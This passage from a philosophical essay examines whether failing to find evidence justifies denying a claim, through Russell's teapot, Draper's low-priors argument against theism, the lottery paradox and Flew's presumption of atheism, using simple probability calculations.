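A better search would lower it further. If the chance of missing both arguments were only 5%, the probability would fall to about 0.22. But it could never fall below 0.2, the probability of $H$ if there are no good arguments for it. The theorem has this limit in general, because a failed search can show at most that there are no good arguments, and $H$ then has whatever probability it has without them. If that probability were 0.5, even a perfect search that found nothing would leave her undecided. Eva and Hartmann therefore show that the failed search in Hanson's inference can lower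 a claim's probability, but reaching Scriven's conclusion takes a further premise.

The fourth condition may also fail when the claim concerns God. It implies that, for a given number of good arguments, God's existence has no effect on whether anyone finds them. If God wanted people to find them, he might help, and a failure to find any would be stronger evidence against his existence than the theorem suggests. If he preferred to stay hidden, the failure would be weaker evidence.

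Eva and Hartmann think the most pressing objection is that the same reasoning works against not-$H$, which is Plantinga's problem in another form. Someone who has found no good argument that God *doesn't* exist can use the theorem to raise the probability that God exists. The objection is serious because people mostly want to use such reasoning when they have found no good arguments on either side. In the example, her failure to find an argument for $H$ had a likelihood ratio of 3 to 4. If she has also failed to find an argument against $H$, and that failure has a ratio of 4 to 3, the two cancel out and the probability of $H$ returns to 0.40, provided the failures are independent given whether $H$ is true.

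Eva and Hartmann accept that a person who counts only one of these failures is generally guilty of "selective epistemic vision", and that this may be a fatal flaw in Hanson's argument. They reply that a person sometimes has beliefs about the possible arguments for a claim but none about the possible arguments against it, and may then count the first failure alone. They mention Hanson's view that there are no independent arguments against a thing's existence, because arguing against goblins just means pointing out that nobody has a good argument for them. If so, someone who considers only the arguments in favour leaves nothing out.

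Their reply is hard to apply to God. Rowe's argument from evil and the arguments from hiddenness, whether or not they succeed, are independent arguments against God's existence, since they do more than criticise the arguments for it. Having no opinion about arguments against a claim is also different from knowing that there are none. If she has never looked for any, she could start, but until she does, not having found one is no evidence for $H$, just as the expedition whose truck broke down had no evidence about fossils.

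A better reason to treat the two failures differently would be that arguments for a claim are easier to find than arguments against it. If a creature existed, somebody might photograph it, while its non-existence would leave nothing to photograph. Suppose her failure to find an argument against $H$ favors $H$ by only 1.1 to 1. After she counts both failures, the probability of $H$ is about 0.35, still below the 0.40 she started with. This supports some of the asymmetry Hanson wanted, but its size depends on what evidence the creature would have left and how well anyone has looked.

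## Teapots, simplicity and prior probability

A failed search can't explain why people deny that McLaughlin's hippogriff exists. Nobody has searched the planets of Vega for animals, and no instrument on Earth could have detected one. Bertrand Russell's much more famous orbiting teapot raises the same puzzle.

### What Russell wrote

In *Is There a God?* (1952), an article that the London magazine *Illustrated* commissioned but never printed, Russell complained that many religious people expect sceptics to disprove received dogmas, when dogmatists ought to prove them. He imagined claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars, and that it is too small for any telescope to show. Nobody could disprove this, but if he added that it was therefore presumptuous to doubt the teapot, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. He thought that if ancient books affirmed the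 teapot and children learned about it at school, a doubter would seem eccentric instead.

In this passage Russell defends a right to doubt but does not argue for denial. Elsewhere in the article he declines to say that the universe has no purpose, and says only that there is "no shred of evidence" that it has one. In 1958 he went further, writing that nobody thinks the teapot likely enough to matter in practice and that he thought the Christian God just as unlikely.

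Later writers have used the teapot, or often a Flying Spaghetti Monster or an Invisible Pink Unicorn, to argue against agnostics. Practical Ethics' *Why God isn't really a teapot* (2010) finds little resemblance between these arguments and Russell's original one. The newer argument is that we don't suspend judgement about the teapot, even though we can't disprove its existence, so we shouldn't suspend judgement about God either. This argument needs a reason to deny that the teapot exists, and Russell's article did not give one.

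### When silence is worth nothing

Astronomers would fail to see Russell's teapot whether or not it was there. The likelihood ratio of their failure is therefore 1. If $T$ is the claim that there is a teapot and $S$ is the astronomers' failure to see one, the probability of $T$ stays where it was:

$$P(T \mid S) = P(T)$$

What the astronomers say should not change anyone's estimate of the probability that the teapot exists, whether that estimate started at one in a billion or at 50%. If it is reasonable to deny that the teapot exists, then, the reason must be that its prior probability is low.

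McLaughlin's hippogriff works the same way. He imagines telling us that it is alive and well, then admitting that he has no grounds for saying so, and he expects us to reject the claim out of hand. In *Weak Agnosticism Defended*, Oppy (1994) imagines an agnostic replying that this admission takes away our reason to accept the claim without giving us a reason to disbelieve it. The agnostic seems right. A sincere assertion is normally some evidence for what the speaker asserts. By admitting that he has no grounds, McLaughlin cancels that evidence and returns us to the probability we started from. The agnostic allows that we may have good independent reasons to think the claim very unlikely, but we had those reasons before McLaughlin spoke.

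Miller (2018), in *The intrinsic probability of theism*, holds that who must prove what, about flying teapots and about God, depends on each claim's *intrinsic* probability, which is how probable it is before one counts any evidence. An ordinary prior probability, by contrast, may already include a great deal of background knowledge. The claim that a hippogriff exists is improbable partly because of its content, while the claim about the teapot is improbable mainly because of what we know about teapots.

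### Details and background knowledge

Every way for a detailed claim to be true is also a way for a less detailed version of it to be true. Adding a detail can therefore never raise a claim's probability:

$$P(X \text{ and } Y) = P(X) \times P(Y \mid X) \leq P(X)$$

People who invent undisprovable creatures tend to pile on details. In 1913 the historian J. B. Bury imagined a race of donkeys on a planet of Sirius who speak English and spend their time discussing eugenics. McLaughlin's claim is nearly as demanding, since all of the following must be true:

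1. Vega has at least five planets.
2. The fifth can support life.
3. Large animals live there now.
4. One of them is part eagle and part horse.
5. It has three heads.

Suppose that each item has a probability of 0.2, given that the ones above it are true. The probability of the whole claim is then $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, or about one in 3,000, the same as for five independent details at 0.2 each. The first two items alone have a probability of 0.04. These figures are too high for a hippogriff, because even on a planet full of large animals, the chance of finding one that is part eagle and part horse is far below 0.2.

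The number of details in a claim is a poor guide to its prior probability by itself, because some details barely lower it. "A teapot with a spout" is hardly less probable than "a teapot". Miller points out that adding an afterlife to the claim that God exists lowers its probability only to the extent that God might exist without providing one. If God's existence guaranteed an afterlife, the addition would not lower the probability at all.

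The detail in the teapot's description doesn't explain why we deny that the teapot exists. Sharlow points out in *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism* that Russell could have chosen an oblong rock with two craters. That description is about as specific as "china teapot", and nobody has observed the rock either, but we would be foolish to deny that it exists, because we know that space contains many rocks of all shapes. If only one rock in 10,000 fitted the description and there were 100,000 rocks in the right region, the chance that at least one fitted it would be over 99.9%.

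Somebody has to make a china teapot, and for one to orbit the sun, somebody must also have launched it, or a freak event must have thrown it off the Earth. Plantinga adds that no country with a space programme would waste money on this, and that we would have heard about it if one had. His second point is the no-news shortcut again, this time relying on newspapers rather than telescopes. So the teapot is a slightly unfair example of a claim with no evidence on either side, because a good deal of what we know counts against it, even though telescopes provide no evidence.

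Sharlow similarly replaces the Flying Spaghetti Monster with an unknown bird the size of a sparrow in the interior of the Amazon jungle. We have no evidence for that bird, but few people would bet their lives that it doesn't exist. Sharlow thinks we should neither believe in it nor firmly deny it. But we can deny the Invisible Pink Unicorn without knowing anything about unicorns, since nothing can be both invisible and pink.

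Sharlow concludes that the teapot argument is circular. We find it silly to believe in the teapot because we already know that teapots in space are improbable. The comparison therefore works against God only if we already know that God is improbable, and then we don't need the teapot. An atheist might cite independent evidence against God, but Sharlow replies that this evidence would count just as much without the teapot.

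The charge is fair against anyone who uses the teapot to show that God does not exist. But the teapot still refutes one argument for agnosticism, that we must suspend judgement about anything we can neither observe nor disprove. We can do neither with the teapot, yet it is reasonable to deny that it exists. An agnostic who accepts this has to explain why God is more like the unknown bird than like the teapot.

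### Two versions of Ockham's razor

McLaughlin's own reason for denying the hippogriff was Ockham's razor, which could mean either of two rules:

- If nothing gives us a reason to assume that a thing exists, do not assert that it exists.
- If nothing gives us a reason to assume that a thing exists, deny that it exists.

Someone who suspends judgement about the storm on Jupiter obeys the first rule and breaks the second. McLaughlin needs the second.

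The difference matters for what van Inwagen (2005) calls the superfluity argument in *Is God an Unnecessary Hypothesis?*. He finds a version of it among the objections that Thomas Aquinas set out to answer in the thirteenth century. The premises of its modern form are that the only possible reason to believe in God would be that we needed him to explain something we observe, and that science can explain everything we observe without him. The conclusion is that there is no reason to believe that he exists. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion supports only the first rule. An atheist who wants to deny that God exists has to add the second.

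Van Inwagen doubts even the first rule. According to the University of Notre Dame, he considers several arguments that we should not believe in God, such as that God is not needed to explain any natural thing, or that no argument forces us to believe in him. He rejects them all because he thinks that lacking a cogent argument for a thesis is never enough by itself to make accepting it irrational. This seems too strong. Someone who firmly believes, without any argument, that the number of stars is even looks irrational for just that reason. Van Inwagen could reply that this person's mistake is to ignore an obvious symmetry between even and odd. That would save his claim, but a critic could then look for a similar mistake in belief in God.

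Probability theory supports the first rule better than the second. Suppose a theory $T$ explains everything we have observed, and $X$ is some further thing that it does not mention. Adding $X$ to the theory can't make it more probable, but neither can adding the denial of $X$. The two longer theories share out the probability of the shorter one:

$$P(T \text{ and } X) + P(T \text{ and not-}X) = P(T)$$

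The safest course is to assert $T$ and say nothing about $X$. To deny $X$ as well, one needs a reason to think that most of the probability of $T$ belongs to the version in which $X$ is false.

### Is a simpler theory more likely to be true?

The missing reason might be that the world tends to be simple. Miller notes that scientists try to limit the number of *kinds* of thing in a theory. They explain thousands of species and substances by a few kinds of particle and force, but accept billions of atoms that nobody will ever detect. Miller thinks this also explains why, before looking at any evidence, we think unicorns probably don't exist. On this view, the hippogriff would be a new kind of thing, but one more cratered rock would not.

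Oppy's agnostic answers that when the evidence can't settle which theory is true, we choose the simpler one only because it is easier to use. How simple a theory looks also depends partly on our notation. A property that now takes a paragraph to describe might later get its own word, and it would be odd if inventing that word made the theory more likely to be true.

But if simplicity is never a sign of truth, we have to suspend judgement about much more than hippogriffs. Any set of points on a straight line also lies on infinitely many wiggly curves, and we can't tell from the data which curve the next point will follow. The hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with false memories and fossils, fits our evidence as well as the usual view does. Oppy's agnostic tries to reject such sceptical hypotheses because each makes its believer special, for instance by giving her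 lifetime a peculiar place in history. As Oppy says, this gives up the idea that only evidence counts. An agnostic who may reject a hypothesis for making her special has no obvious reason to object when others reject one for being complicated.

Simplicity must therefore carry some weight, but it is hard to say how much. We trust it most when choosing between rival explanations of the same facts, like the straight line and the wiggly curves. It is less clear whether simplicity counts against something like the hippogriff, which doesn't explain any facts or compete with anything that does. We hardly need to settle that here, because the hippogriff's details and what we know of biology are enough to make it improbable.

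### Is God relevantly like a teapot?

Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, argues that the comparison with God fails for two reasons. First, it assumes that atheism is the more plausible view to begin with, which is close to Sharlow's complaint. Second, two people who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, while a theist and an atheist cannot. The theist thinks God explains why the universe exists and is the way it is, and the atheist is committed to saying that something else explains it or that nothing does.

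A naturalist, who believes that only natural things exist, might answer that she and the theist can agree about every natural thing and every law of nature. The theist then adds one more being, much as the believer in the teapot adds one more object. The naturalist also doesn't have to know the right explanation to reject the theist's, just as a detective can conclude that the butler is innocent without having found the murderer.

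This answer only partly meets Garvey's objection. A detective who clears the butler usually has evidence that he was elsewhere, and would be wrong to clear him merely because butlers rarely commit murder. If God might explain why there is a universe, the universe is possible evidence for God, and we have to ask how probable the universe would be without him. People who deny the teapot don't have to ask a similar question about any fact about the world. Vallicella objects more bluntly that we have "all sorts of reasons" to believe in God, whether or not atheists find them compelling, and no reason to believe in the teapot.

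Van Inwagen returned to the subject in "Russell's China Teapot" (2012), where he called the teapot a fine piece of rhetoric. He thought it was unclear what the argument was, and that attempts to clarify it showed how weak it was. A defender could argue as follows. A claim with no evidence for or against it keeps its prior probability. God's existence is such a claim, and its prior probability is as low as the teapot's. So we should deny God's existence as we deny the teapot's. This version is clear enough, but it depends on premises about God that the teapot does not support, so an atheist who uses them has to defend them directly.

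### How specific is the claim that God exists?

The philosopher Robin Le Poidevin proposed in 2010 that a claim's intrinsic probability, meaning its probability before any evidence is considered, depends on how specific it is. A less specific claim is more probable because there are more ways for it to be true. He defined theism broadly, as the claim that some being intentionally caused the universe and is the ultimate source of love and moral knowledge. He thought it impossible to show that this claim is either more or less specific than its denial, and he used this as a premise in an argument for agnosticism.

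Counting the ways a claim could be true can mislead us about how probable it is. Oppy discusses an argument, inspired by the philosopher Peter Forrest, that for every uncreated world there are infinitely many created ones, each with a different creator, so our world almost certainly has a creator. The philosopher David Lewis suggested a reply using whole numbers. We can sort them into groups that each contain one prime and infinitely many non-primes, which suggests that a number picked at random will not be prime. But we can also sort them into groups that each contain one non-prime and infinitely many primes, which suggests the opposite. Oppy's agnostic adds that there may also be infinitely many ways for a world to be uncreated.

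The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Le Poidevin never shows that specificity is the only thing that matters. One claim might be that all emeralds are green, and another that emeralds are green if someone observes them before the year 2100 and blue otherwise. Both fix the colour of every emerald, but hardly anyone would call them equally probable. Le Poidevin could reply that specificity is the only criterion on which everyone agrees. That is true, but philosophers can agree that one emerald claim is more probable while disagreeing about which criterion explains why.

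### The low priors argument

Paul Draper, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defends an argument for atheism that avoids comparing theism with its bare denial. His target is *omni-theism*, the claim that there is an eternal, non-physical, all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect creator. He compares it with *source physicalism*, the view that the physical world came first and produced all minds. The argument has two premises:

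1. Taken as a whole, the evidence supports source physicalism at least as well as it supports omni-theism.
2. Before any evidence comes in, omni-theism is many times less probable than source physicalism.

If both claims are true, omni-theism is still many times less probable than source physicalism once the evidence is in, and so very probably false, even if source physicalism is itself improbable. The two can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. If source physicalism is $k$ times as probable as omni-theism, then omni-theism has a probability of at most $1/(k+1)$.

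Draper supports the second premise by introducing *source idealism*, the view that the mental world came first and produced the physical one. This reverses source physicalism, but the two views are equally specific and assume the same sorts of thing, so Draper gives them the same intrinsic probability. Omni-theism is a very specific form of source idealism. It adds that there was a single mind, which had unlimited power and unlimited knowledge, was eternal, and was morally perfect. If these five additions had a probability of 0.2 each, like the details of the hippogriff, omni-theism would be 0.00032 times as probable as source idealism. Source physicalism would then be 3,125 times as probable as omni-theism, and premise 1 would leave omni-theism with a probability of at most 0.03%.

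Defenders of theism reply that the additions are not separate. Richard Swinburne, a philosopher who has long defended the simplicity of theism, argues that God's other perfections follow, or nearly follow, from unlimited power. If he is right, only the single mind and its unlimited power lower omni-theism's probability much. At 0.2 for each, source physicalism is 25 times as probable as omni-theism, which then has a probability of at most about 4%. Miller also argues that an unlimited degree of a property can be simpler than any particular finite degree, just as a law without exceptions is simpler than one with exceptions. If that raised both figures to 0.5, source physicalism would be only four times as probable as omni-theism, which could then have a probability of up to 20%.

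Some theists also propose that all of God's attributes follow from a single property, perfection, or from the description "the greatest possible being". This is shorter than listing the attributes, but a short description can still refer to something complex. "Hippogriff", for example, is a single word for a creature that is part eagle and part horse. The proposal depends on whether a perfect being would have to be all-powerful, all-knowing and good, and on whether "perfect" describes one simple property.

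Dawkins objects that a mind as powerful as God's would have to be enormously complex, and so enormously improbable. Miller answers that a theory about a complex thing can still be simple. Newton's laws, for example, count as simple even though their consequences are very complicated. This is a good answer if God's mind has no parts that theism leaves unexplained, but the two sides disagree about that.

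The symmetry between the two source views is also open to doubt. Draper assumes that, before any evidence, we have no more reason to expect matter to produce minds than minds to produce matter. Someone who finds one much harder to understand than the other will not start with equal probabilities. Ostrowick (2017) argues that even an appeal to simplicity can't determine the prior probabilities that Swinburne needs for his case for God. The same doubt would apply to a case against God that needs exact figures, though Draper needs only a large ratio.

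The first premise is a claim about all the evidence. Draper accepts that some general facts, such as the existence of consciousness, favour omni-theism, but he accuses theists of ignoring more specific facts that count against it. Given that there is consciousness, source physicalism would lead one to expect its close dependence on the brain, while on omni-theism at least one mind, God's, needs no brain. Likewise, one might expect a God who wanted intelligent life to fix the constants of physics so that life was possible, but one might also expect a universe full of intelligent life.

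Many theists think the evidence is much better than this. Miller cites Timothy and Lydia McGrew's argument that the evidence for the resurrection of Jesus is so strong that only an extremely low prior probability could outweigh it. If the total evidence favoured omni-theism by 100 to 1, a starting ratio of 3,125 to 1 in favour of source physicalism would shrink to about 31 to 1, and omni-theism could have a probability of up to 3%. If the evidence favoured it by 10,000 to 1, omni-theism would be more probable than source physicalism.

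A theist who accepts Wykstra's comparison with a baby and its parents could also object that nobody can tell whether God would make minds depend on brains. But by the same reasoning, nobody can tell whether God would want to create conscious beings or allow for life, so the theist could no longer use consciousness or the conditions for life as evidence for God. Both sides would then have only their prior probabilities to rely on, as Draper wants.

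Philosophers still disagree widely about how low those priors are. *The Probability of God* (Huemer 2025) discusses a debate in which Matthew Adelstein held that God's prior probability is "not too low" and that the evidence raises it above 50%. Huemer considers the probability lower both before and after taking the evidence into account, but declines to give figures.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to gods about whom people make many specific claims. The bare claim that some kind of mind produced the physical world is source idealism, and Draper gives it the same intrinsic probability as source physicalism. If the evidence favoured neither, his reasoning would give no reason to deny source idealism. Believers in a particular religion have a weaker case than defenders of omni-theism, unless their further doctrines follow from omni-theism or have evidence of their own.

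### From "very improbable" to "false"

Draper's argument concludes that omni-theism is very probably false. Oppy's agnostic thinks that a low probability is not enough to justify denying it. The agnostic begins from the great variety of possible creators. Perhaps several beings made the universe, or one that is indifferent to us, or one that made many worlds and prefers the others, or perhaps nobody made it. If the evidence fits all of these hypotheses equally well, the chance that any particular one is true is tiny.

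Oppy's agnostic declines to deny them, and defends this with the example of a lottery. Suppose that a million people have bought one ticket each and exactly one ticket will win. Each ticket has a 99.9999% chance of losing. If this were enough to believe that a ticket will lose, we could believe it of every ticket. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which we know is false. So we should think that a given ticket is very unlikely to win, without believing that it will lose. Likewise, Oppy's agnostic says only that the hippogriff is very unlikely to exist.

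The argument depends on the rule that anyone who may believe each of several claims may also believe all of them together. Those who hold that high probability is enough for belief reject this rule, because every belief carries a small risk of error and the risks add up. The chance that the first 1,000 tickets will all lose is 99.9%, but for the first 500,000 it is 50%, and for the whole million it is zero. A careful historian may likewise have good reason to believe every sentence in her book and still expect a mistake somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this reply very plausible, though it notes that Oppy and others find giving up the rule unacceptable.

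The reply resolves the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why people hesitate to say flatly that a ticket will lose. They stop hesitating once they read the winning number in a newspaper, even if misprints are more common than one in a million. Apparently we want something besides a high probability before we believe, perhaps a connection between our belief and the facts, which the newspaper provides and the odds alone do not. If belief requires such a connection, nobody who relies only on a low prior may deny that the hippogriff exists, however low the prior is.

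That requirement would rule out many ordinary denials. Most people would say without hesitation that there is no grand piano at the bottom of the nearest pond, although they have never looked and have heard nothing about it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that some atheists call themselves agnostics because of a general scepticism that would stop us from claiming to know almost anything.

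The hippogriff also differs from a lottery ticket because one ticket must win, while the hippogriff, the teapot and Bury's donkeys may all be unreal. We can deny all three at once and still almost certainly be right. The lottery is a better model for theories about the origin of the universe, since one of them must be correct. A person can still deny omni-theism and leave the other theories open without contradicting herself, but if all the theories are equally improbable, she needs a reason for singling it out. Oppy defends agnosticism but is unsure how far it differs from denial. He allows that his own view might be better described as "fallibilist atheism", which treats the alternatives as ruled out while admitting that this could be a mistake.

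## Who has the burden of proof

Many arguments about God never get as far as comparing probabilities, because each side insists that the other has to prove its case. In a dialogue by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, Hylas admits that he has no good reason to believe in matter, but decides to keep believing in it until someone gives him a reason to stop. Philonous answers that whoever says that a thing exists should prove it. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) points out that the two disagree about who has the burden, but both assume that one of them must have more of it than the other. Dare and Kingsbury think this assumption is usually wrong when people are trying to find out what is true.

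People use "burden of proof" for at least three things:

- A *rule of debate* determines who has to offer an argument, and who loses if nobody does.
- A *standard of decision* determines how sure someone must be of a claim before acting on it, as when a jury convicts.
- A *rule of belief* determines what to believe about a claim that nobody has adequately supported. Scriven's principle is one example.

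Someone can lose a debate under its rules even though her view is true. The Auckland Debating Association tells adjudicators not to penalise a team for an error of fact or logic unless the other team points it out, so a team can lose to an argument that everyone in the room knows is bad. Courts can also reach a verdict that doesn't match the facts. In a New Zealand case that Dare and Kingsbury describe, police found marijuana in a man's pocket and charged him with possession. The judge ruled that the search had been unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge, but this didn't require anyone to conclude that the man had no marijuana.

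Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish a duty to *have* reasons for a view from a duty to *give* them. They compare reasons to a visa, which a visitor to the United States needs throughout her stay but only sometimes has to show. An astronomer who mentions that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles needs evidence for this, and someone who denied it would need evidence too. But she doesn't have to go through Newton's arguments every time she makes the claim, while a colleague who rejected it would have to give his reasons. The duty to give reasons is uneven because scientists would get little done if they had to defend every settled result again.

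### What a mistake costs

How sure we need to be before acting on a claim depends on what the possible mistakes would cost. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim costs $k$ times as much as wrongly rejecting it, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the claim has probability $p$, the expected cost of accepting it is $(1-p)k$, and the expected cost of rejecting it is $p$. Accepting it is better when

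$$(1-p)k < p, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

If jailing an innocent person is nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. Suppose 100 defendants are each 80% likely to be guilty, and count freeing a guilty person as one unit of harm. Convicting them all would jail about 20 innocent people, which is 180 units of harm. Acquitting them all would free about 80 guilty people, which is 80 units. The jury should therefore acquit each defendant, even though each is probably guilty. But a juror who believed that a particular defendant was innocent would have only a 20% chance of being right.

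Dare and Kingsbury give the example of a handyman whose ladder is too short to reach the gutters. The homeowner offers his own ladder and says it is safe. The handyman should want good evidence of this before he climbs, since it is better that "a hundred gutters go uncleaned" than that one person falls. If we take the hundred literally, $k$ is at least 100, and he should climb only if he is more than 99% sure the ladder is safe. If he is 95% sure, he should stay on the ground, but it would be absurd for him to believe it is *unsafe*.

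When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for accepting a claim is a probability of one half. Aijaz and colleagues describe a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to a fork in the road. Neither wrong turn would be worse than the other, so he should take the road that is more likely to be right. They conclude that people need more evidence for one answer than for the other only when one mistake would be worse. When the only aim is to find the truth, they think a claim and its denial must meet the same standard.

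They argue that evidence which raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its denial by the same amount. This is true, but it doesn't settle how probable either one must be before we believe it. Someone could believe a claim only when it is more than 90% probable and deny it whenever it is less than 49% probable, without making any error about probabilities. To rule this out, we have to add that a person who cares only about truth has no reason to dislike one false belief more than the other. The same standard then applies to the claim and its denial. If she believes a claim only when it is more than 90% probable, she should deny it only when it is less than 10% probable, and suspend judgement in between.

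People easily confuse a reason not to act on a claim with a reason to deny it. In the early 1980s, when doctors thought that stomach acid caused ulcers, two Australian researchers, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, began to report evidence that a bacterium was responsible. The Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected only eight of the 67 submissions for its 1983 meeting, and Marshall's was one of them. He and Warren confirmed the bacterium's role in a clinical trial in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think that the medical profession put too heavy a burden of proof on the new theory. They also note, in the doctors' favour, that the existing drugs were safe and healed about 95% of ulcers within several weeks, while the antibiotics had side effects. This may have been a good reason to wait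 before prescribing antibiotics, but it was not evidence that bacteria did not cause ulcers.

### Flew's presumption of atheism

In *The Presumption of Atheism*, the British philosopher Antony Flew (1972) made the best-known attempt to assign the burden of proof in the debate about God. He argued that the debate should begin from atheism and that the theist must argue for moving away from it.

Flew used "atheist" in an unusual sense, to mean anyone who is not a theist, just as an asymmetrical shape is one that is not symmetrical. He called such a person a *negative* atheist, and someone who says that there is no God a *positive* atheist. He wanted the debate to start from negative atheism, so his presumption of atheism doesn't include denying that God exists.

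Flew called it a presumption of atheism rather than agnosticism because he thought that agnostics concede too much. An agnostic, as he understood the word, accepts that the idea of God makes sense but says she doesn't know whether God exists, while a negative atheist hasn't yet accepted that the idea makes sense. The theist must therefore first explain what he means by "God" and show that such a being could exist, and then give sufficient reason to believe that it does. Flew remarked that people who argue about the Loch Ness Monster can usually skip the first step, because everyone knows roughly what they are looking for.

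Flew modelled his proposal on the presumption of innocence in English law. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, but only by giving sufficient reason to believe it, so a theist likewise doesn't need a strict logical demonstration. The presumption of innocence is also only a starting point, which prosecutors often defeat. Even a prosecutor who is privately certain of the defendant's guilt can respect it, and Flew thought a theist could accept the presumption of atheism in the same spirit. He noted that Aquinas, who was clearly not an atheist, presented his five proofs of God partly in answer to the argument that God is superfluous.

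A presumption can also be the right starting point even if it turns out to be false. The court was right to begin by presuming George Joseph Smith innocent, although he was a murderer. Similarly, Flew said, a successful proof of God's existence would not show that it was wrong to require one from the theist. He compared this requirement with a rule that people who apply for welfare payments must show that they are entitled to them. An office can ask every applicant for documents while believing that nearly all of them are honest, so such a rule need not treat them all as frauds, as a former leader of the Labour Party had complained it did.

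Flew defended presuming atheism rather than theism by arguing that a presumption is a policy, and that we should judge a policy by its aims. If punishing every guilty person mattered more to us than protecting the innocent, it would be rational to presume guilt. An inquiry into God's existence aims at knowledge, which requires good grounds as well as a true belief. Until somebody produces good grounds for believing that God exists, Flew said, the only reasonable position is negative atheism or agnosticism.

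A theist who offers no argument loses the debate, but this doesn't show that there is no God. Flew allowed that the theist may still be reasonable in believing. He imagined a general whose usually reliable intelligence officers are sure that enemy tanks are in a town. The tanks have left, but the general is sensible to believe the report and keep his flank covered. Flew's presumption concerns whether the claim is well founded, not whether a particular person was foolish to accept it.

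### Is the presumption neutral?

The philosopher Donald Evans replied to Flew in the same issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* with *A Reply to Flew's “The Presumption of Atheism”* (1972). He restated Flew's proposal as a rule for deciding who wins a debate. Under this rule, who has to give an argument depends on the motion. If the motion is "this house affirms the existence of God", the theist has to prove it or lose, even if his opponents say nothing. If the motion is that the house affirms God's non-existence, the atheist has to prove that or lose.

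Flew said it was scandalous to claim knowledge about matters of eternal life and death without adequate grounds. According to Odoj (2014), in *Is “The Presumption of Atheism” in Fact a Neutral Procedure*, Evans pointed out that this is equally scandalous when a positive atheist does it. Evans is right, and Flew could have agreed, since Flew never said that positive atheists don't need grounds. But then Flew's argument supports a presumption against both theism and positive atheism, and it is hard to see why he called it the presumption of atheism.

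Odoj suspects that Flew singled out theists because he thought, without saying so, that wrongly believing in God is worse than wrongly denying him. She describes three people with different standards. One requires 95% certainty to believe in God or to deny that he exists. Another requires 90% to believe but only 51% to deny, and a third requires 51% to believe and 90% to deny. If all three think God's existence is 45% probable, the person who needs only 51% to deny becomes an atheist, and the others suspend judgement. If the probability rises to 55%, the person who needs only 51% to believe becomes a theist, and the others suspend judgement. Odoj thinks that Flew's procedure isn't neutral, because it resembles the standards of the person who needs 90% to believe and 51% to deny.

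A 90% standard for belief makes sense if a false belief is nine times as bad as missing a truth, and a 51% standard if it is only slightly worse. Odoj argues that people can reasonably disagree about how much worse it is. One person may fear giving up much of her life to the rules of a false religion, while another may think it a serious wrong not to honour a God who exists.

Flew's article doesn't support Odoj's numbers. Someone who is 51% confident that God does not exist is a positive atheist, and Flew did not offer positive atheism as the reasonable position when there are no grounds for belief. Odoj's complaint does apply to debates in practice. If only the theist has to argue, everyone will look for faults in the arguments for God and ignore the arguments against. Flew admitted that his approach makes theism look "more difficult and precarious", though he thought this was because it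 exposes real difficulties.

In *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, Walton and Macagno (2010) distinguish between a *dissent* and a *dispute*. In a dissent, only one person defends a thesis, and the other wins by casting enough doubt on it. In a dispute, each person has a thesis to defend. A theist arguing with a negative atheist is in a dissent, so it is fair that only the theist has to make a case. A theist arguing with someone who says that there is no God is in a dispute, so both have to make a case. Flew's rule works well for a dissent, but an atheist who relied on it in a dispute would be claiming a privilege he had not justified.

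Evans proposed replacing Flew's rule with a "presumption of epistemological innocence". Each person would presume that the other has grounds that are good for him, and would have to show the other why he should change his mind. Odoj prefers this because it treats both people alike and lets them weigh evidence differently. It seems a good way for two people with settled convictions to talk. It is less useful to a listener who has no conviction yet and is deciding whether to form one. It would also require us to presume that people with delusions, such as a man who thinks he is Napoleon, have grounds that are good for them.

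### Is agnosticism the default?

The British philosopher Anthony Kenny rejected both presumptions. The encyclopedia article *Anthony Kenny* quotes him as saying that the default is agnosticism, because "a claim to knowledge needs to be substantiated; ignorance need only be confessed." In *Knowledge, belief, and faith*, Kenny (2007) held that the traditional arguments for God and Richard Dawkins's argument against God are all flawed, so the rational response is agnosticism.

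Kenny's remark is hard to fault as a rule of debate, since someone who says only that she doesn't know has no thesis to defend. But admitting ignorance doesn't show that she is right to be undecided. A juror who has watched a clear recording of the theft and still says she doesn't know who did it is being unreasonable. Agnostics also often say more than "I don't know". Aijaz and colleagues point out that someone who says it would be inappropriate to take a view is making a claim, and needs evidence for it like anyone else. Kenny did give reasons for such a claim when he criticised the arguments on both sides.

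Kenny also thought that atheism makes a much stronger claim than theism. People define "God" in many ways, and the atheist has to say that God does not exist under any of these definitions, while the theist has to say only that God exists under at least one. This is true of global atheism but not of local atheism. Also, few theists would be satisfied if God existed only under a definition such as "the universe".

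Kenny and Flew both think that a person without grounds should neither believe in God nor deny that he exists. They differ mainly over whether to call this position atheism, and over whether the concept of God needs a defence of its own. Shoaib Ahmed Malik argued in "Defining Atheism and the Burden of Proof" (2018) that such labels matter, because some recent atheists have widened "atheism" to include a mere lack of belief, and so have conflated it with agnosticism and avoided the burden of defending their denial of God.

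Flew was entitled to define his terms as he liked, and he warned his readers that he was doing so. The problem Malik describes arises when someone changes the meaning of "atheism" halfway through an argument. They may say that atheism is only a lack of belief, so it needs no defence, and later conclude that there is no God because nobody has refuted atheism. But nobody could refute atheism in the first sense, because a lack of belief doesn't claim anything.

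### Three common rules

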